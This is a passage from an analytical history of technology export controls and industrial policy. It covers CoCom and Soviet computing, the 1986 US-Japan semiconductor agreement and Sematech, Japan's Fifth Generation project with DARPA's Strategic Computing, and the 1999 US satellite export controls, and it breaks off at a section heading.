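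| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 | Soviet versions of DEC's PDP-11 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 | Ryad and IBM's System/360 and System/370 |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 | Disk systems |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 | The American Cray-1 of 1976, with no Soviet equivalent expected before 1985 |

This method favours a country that can make a few good machines but not many. Firms outside the Communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Allowing for quantity, quality and value for money added about four years to the estimated lag in mainframes. Low output also slowed improvement, because manufacturers find and fix faults in their processes by producing in volume.

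The difference between first deliveries and mass production may explain why a 1986 CIA report, which Merton cites, put the Soviet semiconductor industry as a whole eight to nine years behind. That report described export controls as only "possibly" a factor and placed more blame on Soviet production and management. The 1985 report mainly blames rigid planning, secrecy, production quotas, managers with little reason to take risks, and officials who feared that computers would loosen their control of information. It does not list export controls among the main causes.

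Others judged the controls more effective. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort and had served on the Bucy panel, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. He was judging his own programme, and he did not say how much of the lead was due to the controls. In 1981 the economist Philip Hanson concluded from a study of Soviet acquisitions of Western technology that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military power. His conclusion concerns delay in military development, so it doesn't contradict the CIA's doubts about the semiconductor industry.

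The Pentagon also had documents from a Soviet source code-named Farewell, a former engineer in Directorate T. It used them to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s. But the CIA expected the lead in computers to grow slightly during the rest of the 1980s.

None of these estimates isolates the effect of the controls, because none includes a case without them. *U.S. sensitive technology export controls toward China* (Levin, Hsu and Cho, 2023) offers a rough comparison over time. The United States loosened its controls in 1969 and tightened them about ten years later, but the gap persisted throughout. This is only weak evidence that the controls were not the main cause, because Soviet industry was switching to copied designs while the controls were looser, and smuggling continued after they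 were tightened.

Pentagon studies cited in a National Academy of Sciences report estimated that free access to the controlled technology would save the Soviet military $500 million to $1 billion a year and force the United States to spend an extra $7.3–14.6 billion on defence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. Both ends of the second range are exactly 14.6 times those of the first, so the estimated benefit of the controls depends heavily on one multiplier. The academy put the cost to American exporters at $9.3 billion a year, according to *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse*. It is unclear from these figures whether the controls were worth their cost.

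### Poor absorption or successful denial

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union obtained much of the technology it wanted but could not absorb it, spread it or turn it into commercial products. Factory managers risked missing their quotas if they installed a new process. Suppliers in different industries had few direct links, and little technology passed between the military and civilian sectors. The idle photocopiers and the Yerevan factory are good evidence for this argument, which fits Ding's diffusion theory.

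Other evidence suggests that denying the Soviet Union technology made a difference. A separate CIA memorandum reported that the controls had so far kept it from acquiring the technology it "desperately" needed to mass-produce integrated circuits. The 1985 report predicted that obtaining complete factories or detailed production know-how would narrow particular gaps, at least temporarily. Merton considers the Soviet Union's intense lobbying against the controls perhaps the best indirect evidence that they worked. Galeev and Sastry go further, concluding that CoCom worked "for all intents and purposes", although they describe its enforcement as poor.

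Lind and Mastanduno's case contains a tension. They cite the Pentagon's estimate that Soviet acquisitions halved the American lead in microelectronics. That would mean Soviet industry had absorbed a good deal of the technology it acquired, but if it absorbed very little, the acquisitions can't have done much harm.

The two claims are easier to reconcile if some parts of the Soviet economy absorbed technology better than others. The armed forces had priority for money, equipment and talented engineers, and the CIA believed that high-priority projects had enough computers. Other users faced the shortages. A shipyard with an urgent military task made good use of a few imported machines, while ordinary design offices left their photocopiers idle. The controls therefore probably delayed some weapons programmes, where a few machines could make a large difference, but they explain much less of the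 Soviet Union's general lag in computing.

### Lessons for controls on China

Lind and Mastanduno draw three lessons from CoCom: control lists grow, controlled goods leak, and allies quarrel. The lists grew partly because politicians used them to punish Soviet behaviour. After Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks from the Kama River plant, which had Western equipment, industrial machinery that had seemed harmless became controversial. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in shops. Longer lists were harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to cheat.

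The allies' worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on Poland and the Soviet Union and applied them to foreign companies too, while European firms had contracts for a pipeline project with the Soviet Union. European governments told their firms to honour the contracts. The allies quarrelled even though they shared a military threat and did no more than a tenth of their trade with the Warsaw Pact.

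Lind and Mastanduno expect controls on China to be harder to sustain than those on the Soviet Union. China is a far more important trading partner, it can retaliate by withholding critical minerals, and its firms are much better at absorbing technology. Levin and colleagues agree that China absorbs technology better than the Soviet Union did, but they argue that similar organisational problems still hold back its innovation and may protect the American lead more than export controls do. Chinese companies' progress in chips and AI models since they wrote in April 2023 supports Lind and Mastanduno's view. Galeev and Sastry compare the wasteful stockpiling of AI chips by Chinese companies and local governments to the behaviour of Soviet ministries, but they note that Beijing is trying to improve coordination and that China can recruit foreign engineers on a scale the Soviet Union never could.

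These writers also disagree about whether the West needs a new CoCom. CoCom's members agreed to lift many restrictions in June 1990, after the fall of the Berlin Wall, and disbanded it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, includes Russia and lets each member make its own licensing decisions. Allied controls on chipmaking tools for China therefore depend on separate negotiations between governments. Galeev and Sastry want stronger joint institutions because exporters can otherwise undercut one another. Lind and Mastanduno oppose a formal body because it would make countries such as South Korea choose publicly between the United States and China, one of their largest markets. Some might refuse to join.

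## Japan's rise in memory chips and the American response

Japan was an American ally and a member of CoCom, so the United States did not try to cut it off from advanced technology. By the early 1980s, Japanese firms were making some chips better than American firms did. The United States responded by setting minimum prices for Japanese exports, demanding a larger share of the Japanese market, and paying about half the cost of a joint research programme at home. American firms regained the lead in world chip sales in the 1990s, but not in memory chips, where the dispute had begun.

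### Why yield decides the cost of a memory chip

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips temporarily hold the data a computer is using. One firm's DRAM does the same job as another's, so buyers mainly compare price and reliability. *Trade Policies and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) describes clear generations of DRAM, starting with the 1K chip of 1970, which stored about a thousand bits. A chip with four times the capacity followed every three years, up to the 1M chip of 1985. Once a new chip cost no more per bit than the old one, sales of the old one could disappear within months.

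Manufacturers make many chips at once on a wafer of silicon, and faults ruin some of them. The yield is the share of chips that work. If a wafer cost $1,000 to process and held 200 chips, each working chip would cost $20 at a 25% yield but $6.67 at a 75% yield. Engineers raise the yield by tracing the causes of faults as production goes on, which economists call learning by doing. Firms that have already produced a lot therefore tend to have lower costs, and a firm that starts making a generation of chips late has little time to catch up before the next generation arrives.

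Research and factories are expensive, but the materials and labour for one more chip cost little. Firms therefore keep their factories running in a slump and cut prices, as they did in 1981 and 1985. A firm that stops investing during a slump saves money but may miss the start of the next generation of chips.

### What explains Japan's gains

Between 1978 and 1986, Japanese firms' share of the world DRAM market rose from under 30% to 75%, while the American share fell from 70% to 20%. By mid-1985, each country had about 45% of the market for chips of all kinds.

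American chipmakers blamed the Japanese government, and in particular the VLSI ("very large-scale integration", meaning more circuits on each chip) project of 1976–1980. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) ran the project with Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba, which shared a laboratory for basic technology but developed their products separately. METI, the ministry's successor, puts the budget at about ¥73 billion, of which the government paid ¥29 billion. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project* gives the same subsidy and a similar total. CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy from the 1970s to Today* says that the government invested $300 million. That was roughly the whole budget at the exchange rates of the time, so CSIS's figure probably includes the companies' share.

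CSIS argues that industrial policy helped Japanese firms gain market share, whereas Irwin considers MITI's role greatly exaggerated. In 1986 the American government spent about ten times as much on semiconductor research as the Japanese government did, although mostly for defence. It is also hard to credit the VLSI project with the first gains, since Japanese firms had already taken 40% of the market for 16K chips by 1979. Fransman (2009), in *The VLSI Research Project, 1976–1980*, finds that Japan had narrowed the technology gap considerably before the project began, partly because of earlier government policies. State support may therefore have mattered more over the long run than the project's budget suggests.

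Japan protected its chipmakers with import quotas until 1975, which gave them a secure market in which to gain experience. The American share of the Japanese market hardly changed after the quotas ended. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which represented American chipmakers, suspected that hidden government pressure was the reason. Irwin gives more weight to the structure of the industry. Ten large electronics companies made 80% of Japan's chips and used half of all the chips sold there, and they preferred to buy from one another under long-standing arrangements.

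Japanese chips were also of higher quality. In March 1980 a manager at Hewlett-Packard, an American computer maker, presented tests of more than 300,000 DRAMs from Japan and America. According to the HP Memory Project's *HP Memories*, a company memoir, the Japanese chips were up to ten times as reliable in use. The Los Angeles Times (1995) puts the difference at 27 to one. Hewlett-Packard's figures for 16K chips explain both numbers. The three Japanese suppliers had failure rates of 0.010–0.019% per thousand hours, and the three American ones had rates of 0.059–0.267%. The average American rate was ten times the Japanese average, and the worst American supplier's rate was about 27 times that of the best Japanese one.

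American chipmakers disputed the results at first but then improved quickly. When Hewlett-Packard ran new chips under stress to expose early faults, the average failure rate for American suppliers fell from 0.97% in the first half of 1980 to 0.35% in the second. The Japanese average stayed at about 0.25%. Yet Japanese firms took 70% of the 64K market by the end of 1981 and later more than 80% of the 256K market. Poor American quality helped them win customers, but it can't fully explain these later gains.

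Steady investment better explains Japan's rise in memory chips. American firms were cautious about building factories after the slump of 1974–75 and could not meet demand when it surged in 1977. Japanese firms filled the gap with 16K chips, then did the same with 64K chips after the next slump. From 1978 to 1985, Japanese firms put about 28% of their sales into new plant and equipment, compared with 16% for American firms. Many had close ties to a large bank that owned some of their shares, and Irwin cites research showing that Japanese firms with such ties invested more than others when money was short. The American firms that sold chips on the open market were smaller, made little else and had no such ties.

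### Price floors and the 20% target

Prices collapsed again in 1985, and most American producers stopped making DRAMs. Fifteen American companies had made the 4K chip and twelve had made the 16K chip, but by the end of that year only Texas Instruments and Micron still made DRAMs to sell to other companies. IBM and AT&T made them for their own use.

American producers complained that Japan's market was closed to them and that Japanese firms were dumping, which means selling abroad below a price that officials consider fair. Micron filed a dumping case in June 1985, and in December the Commerce Department took the unprecedented step of starting one of its own. It provisionally set duties of 20% to 109% on the newer DRAMs. These findings did not prove that Japanese firms were selling at a loss, because the department's fair price included a profit of at least 8%. Only one Japanese firm provided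 profit figures for 64K chips that the department could verify, and it had earned more than 8%.

Japan settled the cases by signing the Semiconductor Trade Agreement in September 1986. Every quarter, the Commerce Department would use each Japanese company's costs to set a minimum price for its sales in the United States. Japan would also monitor its companies' prices in other countries. Without that provision, American computer makers would have paid more for chips than their foreign competitors, and American chipmakers would have faced cheap Japanese chips abroad. In a secret side letter, Japan recognised the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20% of the Japanese market within five years. The American government treated the figure as a promise, though the Japanese government did not.

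MITI tried to raise prices by pressing companies to produce and export less. Many companies evaded its guidelines at first, and traders reportedly bought cheap chips in Asia and smuggled them into the United States from Canada or Mexico. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. He attributed $135 million of this to continued dumping in other countries and $165 million to the lack of progress on market share. The tariffs gave MITI more leverage over the companies. Reagan had lifted the portion tied to dumping by November, but the rest lasted until 1991.

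Foreign firms' share of the Japanese market rose from 8.5% in mid-1986 to 20.2% at the end of 1992, a year later than planned. Irwin attributes the rise mainly to MITI's pressure on Japanese buyers and to the efforts of American firms that had expanded in Japan. He finds little evidence that better American products were responsible. The target therefore seems to have led to sales that American firms would not otherwise have made, at least for a time. The share fell to about 18% in mid-1993.

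### Who gained from dearer memory

DRAM prices normally fall as a generation ages, but the price of a 256K chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. A boom in computer sales was the main cause, according to Irwin, and the production cuts made the shortage worse. The agreement also set price floors for another kind of memory chip, the EPROM, whose price did not surge. American firms had never stopped making EPROMs, so Japanese producers had less power to raise the price.

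Much of the extra money went to the firms the agreement was supposed to restrain. Market analysts estimated that Japanese firms made $1.2 billion in profit on 1M chips in 1988. Baldwin (1994), in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement*, argues that the price floors harmed American industrial interests more than Japanese ones. The floors were set without accounting for how costs fall with experience, and they did not apply inside Japan, so Japanese computer makers could buy memory more cheaply than their foreign competitors.

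Hufbauer and Elliott, whom Irwin cites, roughly estimated that chip users lost $1.2 billion, while American producers gained $260 million and foreign producers gained $835 million. If all the users were American, the United States was about $940 million worse off. The estimate leaves out any long-term benefit from keeping Texas Instruments and Micron in the business. Both did well, and Micron's sales rose sixfold between 1986 and 1988.

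No other American firm returned to DRAMs. In 1989 several companies tried to set up a joint producer, U.S. Memories, but the effort collapsed the following January when large buyers such as Apple would not commit to purchases. The high prices instead sped up the entry of the South Korean firms Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, which the agreement did not cover.

By 1992 Micron was accusing the Korean firms of dumping too. Using information from Micron, the Commerce Department provisionally put Samsung's dumping margin at 87.4%. It cut this to 0.74% after Samsung supplied its production costs, which suggests that early figures in such cases should be treated with caution.

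American computer makers were slow to oppose the agreement. In 1989 IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobby group to represent chip users, and the government told it to agree on a common position with the Semiconductor Industry Association. The new 1991 agreement kept the 20% target but dropped the price floors.

### Sematech

The American counterpart to the VLSI project was Sematech (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"), a research consortium that fourteen American firms formed in 1987–88. The Defense Department paid just under half of Sematech's annual budget of about $200 million. Each firm contributed 1% of its chip sales, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million. Members also lent about 220 of the 400 technical staff at its centre in Austin, Texas. Sematech did not design or sell chips. At first it mainly tested production methods and equipment,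 but by 1991 more than half of its spending went to projects with equipment makers. Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that it had strayed from its original purpose.

A research subsidy matches a rival's investment only if it adds to what firms would have spent anyway. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, consider two ways Sematech could have affected its members' total research spending. It may have raised spending by committing members to research that would benefit the whole industry but that no single firm would have paid for. Or it may have lowered spending by letting members share work that each would otherwise have done separately.

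Irwin and Klenow used data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 American firms, including six of Sematech's fourteen members. They compared members' and non-members' research spending as a share of sales, allowing for lasting differences between firms, each firm's age and previous spending, and industry-wide changes each year. Membership reduced research spending by about 1.4% of sales. At 1991 sales, that was about $300 million a year, or 9% of the sample's research spending. They found no clear effect on investment or productivity.

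Irwin and Klenow interpret the fall as a saving, since the members could learn the same things for less money. They conclude that this benefit does not justify a subsidy, because firms already have good reason to join together when it saves them money.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, dispute both the estimate and the conclusion. Only 38 of the 71 firms manufactured integrated circuits, and all six members were among the 11 with the broadest product ranges, so many of the non-members were poor comparisons. They also found that the published results for spending relative to sales and to assets had been swapped. One regression had shown a fall of 1.04 percentage points, but when they reran it, the fall was only 0.01. They then added more firms and extended the data to 1998. Most of their estimates still pointed to lower spending by members, but the estimates varied widely in size and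 many were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

They object that sharing the early stages of research can make later projects worth doing, so a consortium could save money on some work and still lead to more research overall. They also note that members kept funding Sematech after federal money ended in 1996, and paid more than before. This is good evidence that the firms found it useful, but it also suggests that by then they would pay without a subsidy. Neither study shows that Sematech increased its members' research. The public money probably made research more efficient, whereas the 1981 tax credit rewarded each firm for spending more.

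### A recovery in different products

Intel's memory factories had much higher costs than its Japanese competitors', and the company seemed close to bankruptcy in 1985 and 1986. It left the DRAM business and concentrated on microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. IBM had chosen an Intel processor for its personal computer in 1981, and programs written for that machine also ran on Intel's later chips, so a competitor could not win Intel's microprocessor customers just by making a standard part more cheaply. Intel had licensed Japanese firms to make earlier processors, but it kept production of its 386 chip, introduced in 1985, largely to itself.

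American firms also had the right customers for this change. In 1984, data processing accounted for 44% of American demand for chips and consumer electronics for only 8%, while consumer electronics accounted for 47% of Japanese demand. These figures support Ding's argument that the United States benefited from spreading computers through its economy. They also show a drawback of the price floors, which made computers more expensive to build.

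As microprocessors became a larger part of the chip market, the American share of total sales could rise even if American firms won back no memory customers. Meanwhile, Korean firms competed with Japanese ones for the memory market. The price floors had helped the Korean firms enter and so may eventually have weakened Japan's position, though American officials had not planned this.

Many of the new American firms were "fabless": they designed chips and paid other companies to manufacture them. Of the 46 firms that Flamm and Wang added to the original sample, 19 were fabless. In 1989 a commission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology criticised the American industry as too fragmented. The Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*, summarising a study by Macher, Mowery and Hodges, reports that this fragmentation helped the industry recover.

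Conditions outside the industry also helped American chipmakers. The dollar fell sharply in the second half of the 1980s, which made American chips cheaper abroad. In the 1990s, Japan's economic troubles weakened many of the companies that had been America's strongest competitors (*America's Industrial Resurgence*, Issues in Science and Technology).

Time credited the recovery to new products, trade protection and better manufacturing. The new products probably mattered most, because American firms' total sales recovered even though few of the firms returned to making DRAMs. Trade restrictions helped Texas Instruments and Micron and opened part of the Japanese market. They may also have helped Intel through its worst years by setting a minimum price for EPROMs, which Intel still made. The Sematech consortium had barely begun work when the industry's profits started to rise in 1988, so it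 can't explain the start of the recovery. It may have contributed later by improving American chipmaking equipment.

Employ America's *A Brief History of Semiconductors* (2022) is less favourable about the recovery. It argues that relying on design firms without factories worked at first but left the industry fragile, because these firms cannot develop or benefit from improvements in manufacturing. The United States has since returned to subsidising chip factories.

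## Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and the programmes that answered it

In October 1981, while Japanese firms were taking over the market for memory chips, Japan's trade ministry, MITI, announced that it would develop a new kind of computer that could reason. It called this the fifth generation, counting machines built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and large-scale chips as the first four. The United States, Britain and the European Community responded with research programmes that together cost far more than Japan's. None of the programmes produced the reasoning machine, and commercial microprocessors overtook much of their special hardware.

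### A bet on logic

MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in 1982 under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi. According to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), the project ran until 1992, cost ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) and employed around 100 young engineers. MITI's earlier VLSI project had helped companies catch up in chipmaking. The Fifth Generation project was meant to produce original research, partly to answer the charge that Japan relied on foreign ideas, and ICOT shared its results with researchers abroad. Fuchi told Creative Computing (1984) that short-term benefits did not require a national project because companies could pursue them on their own.

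ICOT chose logic programming as the basis for both its software and its hardware. In most programming languages, the programmer lists the steps the computer should take. In a logic program, the programmer states facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Here is a complete example:

```
parent(tom, ann).
parent(ann, ben).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

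The first two lines record that Tom is a parent of Ann and Ann is a parent of Ben. The third defines X as a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. If a user asks whose grandparent Tom is, the computer puts Tom in place of X, searches for a child of Tom and finds Ann. It then searches for a child of Ann, finds Ben and answers with his name. The computer can also use the same three lines to find Ben's grandparents.

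This style of programming seemed suited to parallel computers, which use many processors at once. If Tom had fifty children, fifty processors could each look for the children of one of them. In *Logic Programming in the Fifth Generation*, Kowalski also expected logic programming to be useful for databases and for specifying what software should do. ICOT could therefore hope to use one language for everything from the processor to the finished application.

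ICOT had to give up part of this idea. In KL1, the language of its parallel machines, a rule can begin with a test. If several rules might apply, the computer chooses one whose test succeeds and never goes back to try the others. This makes the work easier to divide among processors, but programmers have to write the search themselves if they want the computer to explore alternatives.

### How the project became a threat

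In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, warning that Japan was about to take the lead in artificial intelligence. Feigenbaum was a pioneer of expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from human specialists. He told a congressional committee that "the era of reasoning machines is inevitable" and suggested the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which had long funded his work, as one body that could respond.

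Congress took the warning about Japan more seriously than DARPA did. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports that the agency's director, Robert Cooper, and its head of computing research, Robert Kahn, visited Japan and concluded that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong approach. Cooper still used the threat "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. When he asked for $50 million to start a programme, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee urged him to spend substantially more.

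Kahn had wanted more money for computer research anyway, because he thought chips, computer design and AI were all ready for rapid progress. His September 1982 draft justified the spending by citing competition with Japan. His May 1983 draft named the Soviet Union as the rival instead, but still centred on the same three fields. The Japanese project therefore helped Kahn and Cooper get the money but was not the main source of their research plan.

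### Four responses

| Programme | Period | Money | Main aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation (Japan) | 1982–1992 | ¥54.15 billion | Parallel computers that reason by logic |
| MCC (United States) | From 1983 | About $300 million from companies over eight years | Software, computer design, chip packaging and computer-aided design |
| Strategic Computing (United States) | 1983–1993 | $1 billion from the Defense Department | Machine intelligence for military use |
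| Alvey (Britain) | 1984–1990 | £350 million, of which £200 million was public | Software, chips, expert systems and easier-to-use computers |
| ESPRIT, first phase (European Community) | 1984–1988 | 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it public | Chips, software, and office and factory systems |

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a private consortium that opened in September 1983 with nineteen member companies. William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, had called industry leaders together in early 1982. Each company paid to join and then funded the projects it wanted. For three years, only the companies that had funded a project could license its patents. Many members did not want government money because of the paperwork and interference. Congress helped by reducing the damages that joint research ventures could face under antitrust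 law, and more than 173 consortia registered between 1984 and 1991. MCC's best-known project was Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge in logical form. Cyc became a separate company in 1994.

Japan invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project, and a British delegation attended the 1981 conference. The British government instead set up the Alvey programme, which paid companies and universities to work together. The programme strengthened ties between companies and universities but did not secure the British computer industry's independence. In 1990 the Japanese company Fujitsu bought 80% of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

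ESPRIT was a broader response to both American and Japanese competition. It required companies from different member countries to cooperate, and it continued in later phases until 1998. Because it covered so much of information technology, it depended less on reasoning machines than the Japanese project did.

### A vehicle, a co-pilot and a battle planner

The Strategic Computing Initiative was the largest American response. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" based on recent advances in AI, computer science and microelectronics. Kahn wanted to build up the underlying research and see what uses emerged. Cooper thought Congress would pay only for something it could picture, so the plan included a driverless vehicle for the Army, an electronic assistant for Air Force pilots and a battle-planning system for the Navy. According to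 the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Kahn considered naming applications so early something of a fool's errand.

DARPA's targets were far beyond what computers could do at the time. Its autonomous vehicle was to cross 50 kilometres of open country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, find its own route and report on what it saw. DARPA estimated that this would take an expert system with about 6,500 rules, running at 7,000 rule applications a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran at 50 to 100 applications a second.

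DARPA also started work on the applications at the same time as the technology they needed. Martin Marietta, the aerospace company that built the vehicle, had to prepare for public demonstrations before the new vision software was ready, so it relied on existing methods and shortcuts. One obstacle-avoidance program was so specialised that it worked only on roads, and its developers could not even test it in a car park.

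The vehicle improved during 1987. That summer it drove itself over open ground, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks on a route it had planned from a digital map. In November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road, four more than DARPA required, and steered around plastic bins at speeds of up to 8 kilometres an hour. But the Army had little interest in it, and one officer complained that a large, slow, white vehicle would be an easy target. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase. Carnegie Mellon University continued similar work with its own Navlab vehicles.

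DARPA also cancelled the pilot's assistant, although some of its parts proved useful. The battle-management project was more successful. By 1987 the Navy was using one of the project's expert systems at Pearl Harbor to track the readiness of ships in the Pacific, and the system could do in 90 minutes what usually took the staff 15 hours. The Navy had helped develop the software and tested early versions in its command centre, whereas the Army had played little part in the vehicle project. Planning was also an easier problem than vision for the expert systems of the time.

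A later logistics program, DART, helped the armed forces plan transport for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman report a claim that DART's contribution justified all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI, but give no calculation to support it. They find that the work on speech and natural language met or exceeded its targets, while vision and general-purpose expert systems were the greatest disappointments.

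Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme produced useful components but never connected them into an intelligent machine. They attribute much of this to management. Kahn and Cooper never settled their disagreement about applications, both left in 1985, and the programme went through at least eight management schemes. Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 added to the disruption. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. This seems the better explanation for the vehicle, because better coordination could not have supplied a vision method that nobody had invented. Management may better explain why working components so rarely reached the applications.

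### Why the special machines lost

By 1992 ICOT had built parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total and an operating system to run them. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* called them the world's most powerful computers for processing symbols, meaning words and logical statements rather than numbers. It reported that they ran some programs dozens to hundreds of times faster than a single processor could. That was an achievement in parallel programming, but buyers would have compared the machines with ordinary commercial computers.

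ICOT was competing with general-purpose microprocessors that improved every year. As a hypothetical example, suppose engineers start designing a special machine that will be three times as fast as any general-purpose computer on sale at the same price. The design takes four years, and general-purpose computers become 50% faster each year. By the time the special machine is ready, general-purpose computers are about five times as fast as when the design began, so the special machine is only about 60% as fast as they are.

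Sales volume made the problem worse. A $50 million processor design, again an invented figure, adds $50,000 to the price of each machine if the maker sells 1,000, but only $10 to the price of each chip if it sells five million. Makers of popular chips could therefore afford to redesign them often. Most software developers also wrote for the computers people already owned.

Evan Tick, an American computer scientist who had worked at ICOT, wrote one of the evaluations that marked the end of the project. In *ICOT Evaluation Report* (1992), he reported that most foreign researchers praised the project's vision and named the lack of commercially competitive hardware as its main failure. Japanese companies gained some experience in processor design by building the machines, but Tick thought they could have gained it from a more conventional design. According to KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat*,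 ICOT adapted KL1 to run on ordinary Unix computers during a two-year follow-on project that began in 1993. The institute closed in March 1995.

In the United States, DARPA made similar mistakes. It bought researchers computers designed for LISP, the main language of American AI, just as the field was moving to general-purpose workstations. It also supported Thinking Machines' Connection Machine, a parallel computer with about 65,000 simple processors. The computer was fast on suitable problems but difficult to program for most others, and the company eventually stopped making hardware.

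In a 1984 report on military computing, Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360, told DARPA he doubted that AI was as advanced as the agency believed. He recommended more powerful microcomputers, which commercial demand was already improving.

### Trained people and lasting research

Defenders of these programmes point to the people the programmes trained. Tick credits ICOT with bringing together engineers from competing companies, giving them e-mail and foreign contacts, and encouraging them to publish. The project produced an unusually high number of doctorates for a Japanese research organisation, and several of its researchers became professors. Tick, who had a grant to work at ICOT, calls these judgements unsubstantiated, but he saw the changes at first hand. Bibel's *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992) also praises the technical results, especially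 the use of logic as a single framework for designing machines and software.

These are real benefits, but they do not show that the project was a good way to get them. Tick himself recommended a permanent computer science institute, which could train people without having to deliver advanced products by a deadline.

The American evidence supports the same conclusion. DARPA estimated that by autumn 1988 Strategic Computing had helped 100 people earn doctorates and 120 earn master's degrees. One of the programme's most successful investments was MOSIS, an existing service that manufactured chips designed by university researchers. It let them test many different ideas, so its value did not depend on DARPA choosing the right kind of computer.

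### Copying a rival's mistake

Japan's large investment was weaker evidence that the technology would work than it seemed, because many of the ideas had come from the West. European researchers had developed logic programming, and Feigenbaum and other Americans had developed expert systems. When Japan adopted these ideas, Western supporters of them could cite its investment as a reason to spend more on them at home.

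Strategic Computing differed from the Japanese plan in funding several kinds of parallel computer and not depending on logic programming. When machine intelligence proved out of reach, DARPA could therefore shift its effort to fast computers for science and engineering. Roland and Shiman call the programme a great success if its purpose was to answer Japan, because the American lead in AI and software engineering grew over the decade. However, they also credit many other programmes and companies, and note that the Japanese project was on the wrong path before the United States responded. The American lead might therefore have grown without Strategic Computing.

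In *Billion-buck voyage into unknown*, Bowen notes that Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web with almost no financial support, and wonders what the money the programme spent on AI might have done for networking. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since DARPA was funding network research outside the programme.

Strategic Computing gave little attention to neural networks, which learn from examples rather than hand-written rules. Carnegie Mellon later used them in a Navlab vehicle that reached 62 miles an hour on the highway, and they are now the basis of modern AI. More money in the 1980s might not have brought that success much sooner, because computers were then too slow to train large networks.

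## US controls on satellite exports, 1999–2014

After responding to Japan mainly with trade agreements and research money, the United States returned to restrictions in March 1999, when it put commercial satellites under the same export rules as tanks and missiles to keep American know-how from China's missile engineers. By the mid-2000s the American share of world satellite manufacturing had fallen by about a third, and the case became a standard warning that export controls can hurt the country that imposes them. American firms probably lost some orders because of the controls, but the controls explain less of the decline than the warning implies.

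### Two failed launches in China

In 1988 the Reagan administration agreed to let Chinese rockets launch American satellites. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, Congress required a presidential waiver for each launch. The launches carried a military risk because China's Long March rockets shared boosters with its long-range missiles, and advice about the rockets could also improve the missiles.

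A Chinese Long March rocket carrying Apstar-2, a satellite built by the American firm Hughes, exploded in January 1995. Another exploded in February 1996 carrying Intelsat 708, built by Hughes's competitor Loral. *China* (Kan 2003), a Congressional Research Service report, describes what the two firms allegedly did next. Hughes spent six months investigating the first failure with Chinese engineers. The Pentagon later concluded that Hughes had shown the engineers serious flaws in how they calculated the force of the air on the rocket's nose. Hughes replied that the Commerce Department had approved its report on the failure, but a single licensing officer there had done so without consulting the State or Defense Departments.

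After the second failure, insurers demanded an outside review, which a Loral executive chaired. Chinese engineers had already attributed the failure to one part of the guidance system. According to a congressional investigation quoted in the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), the reviewers pointed to two other possible causes and recommended more tests, which "very likely" led the Chinese to the real cause. Loral sent the report to China before consulting the State Department. The company said the reviewers had agreed with the Chinese diagnosis and had passed on no significant technology.

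American agencies disagreed about the damage. At least three classified studies reportedly found that the firms had harmed national security, but the CIA's analysis at the time raised no proliferation concerns. The Pentagon thought Hughes's help had probably not changed the military balance. China reported 27 successful launches in a row between October 1996 and the end of 2002, which is consistent with American advice having helped but does not prove that it did. Loral settled with the government for $20 million in 2002. Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, settled for $32 million in 2003.

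Some members of Congress blamed President Clinton's decision to move satellite licensing from the State Department to the Commerce Department, but that move came in November 1996, after both reviews. Their criticism still had some merit in the Hughes case, because Commerce already licensed some satellites, including Apstar-2.

### What the rules required of a satellite maker

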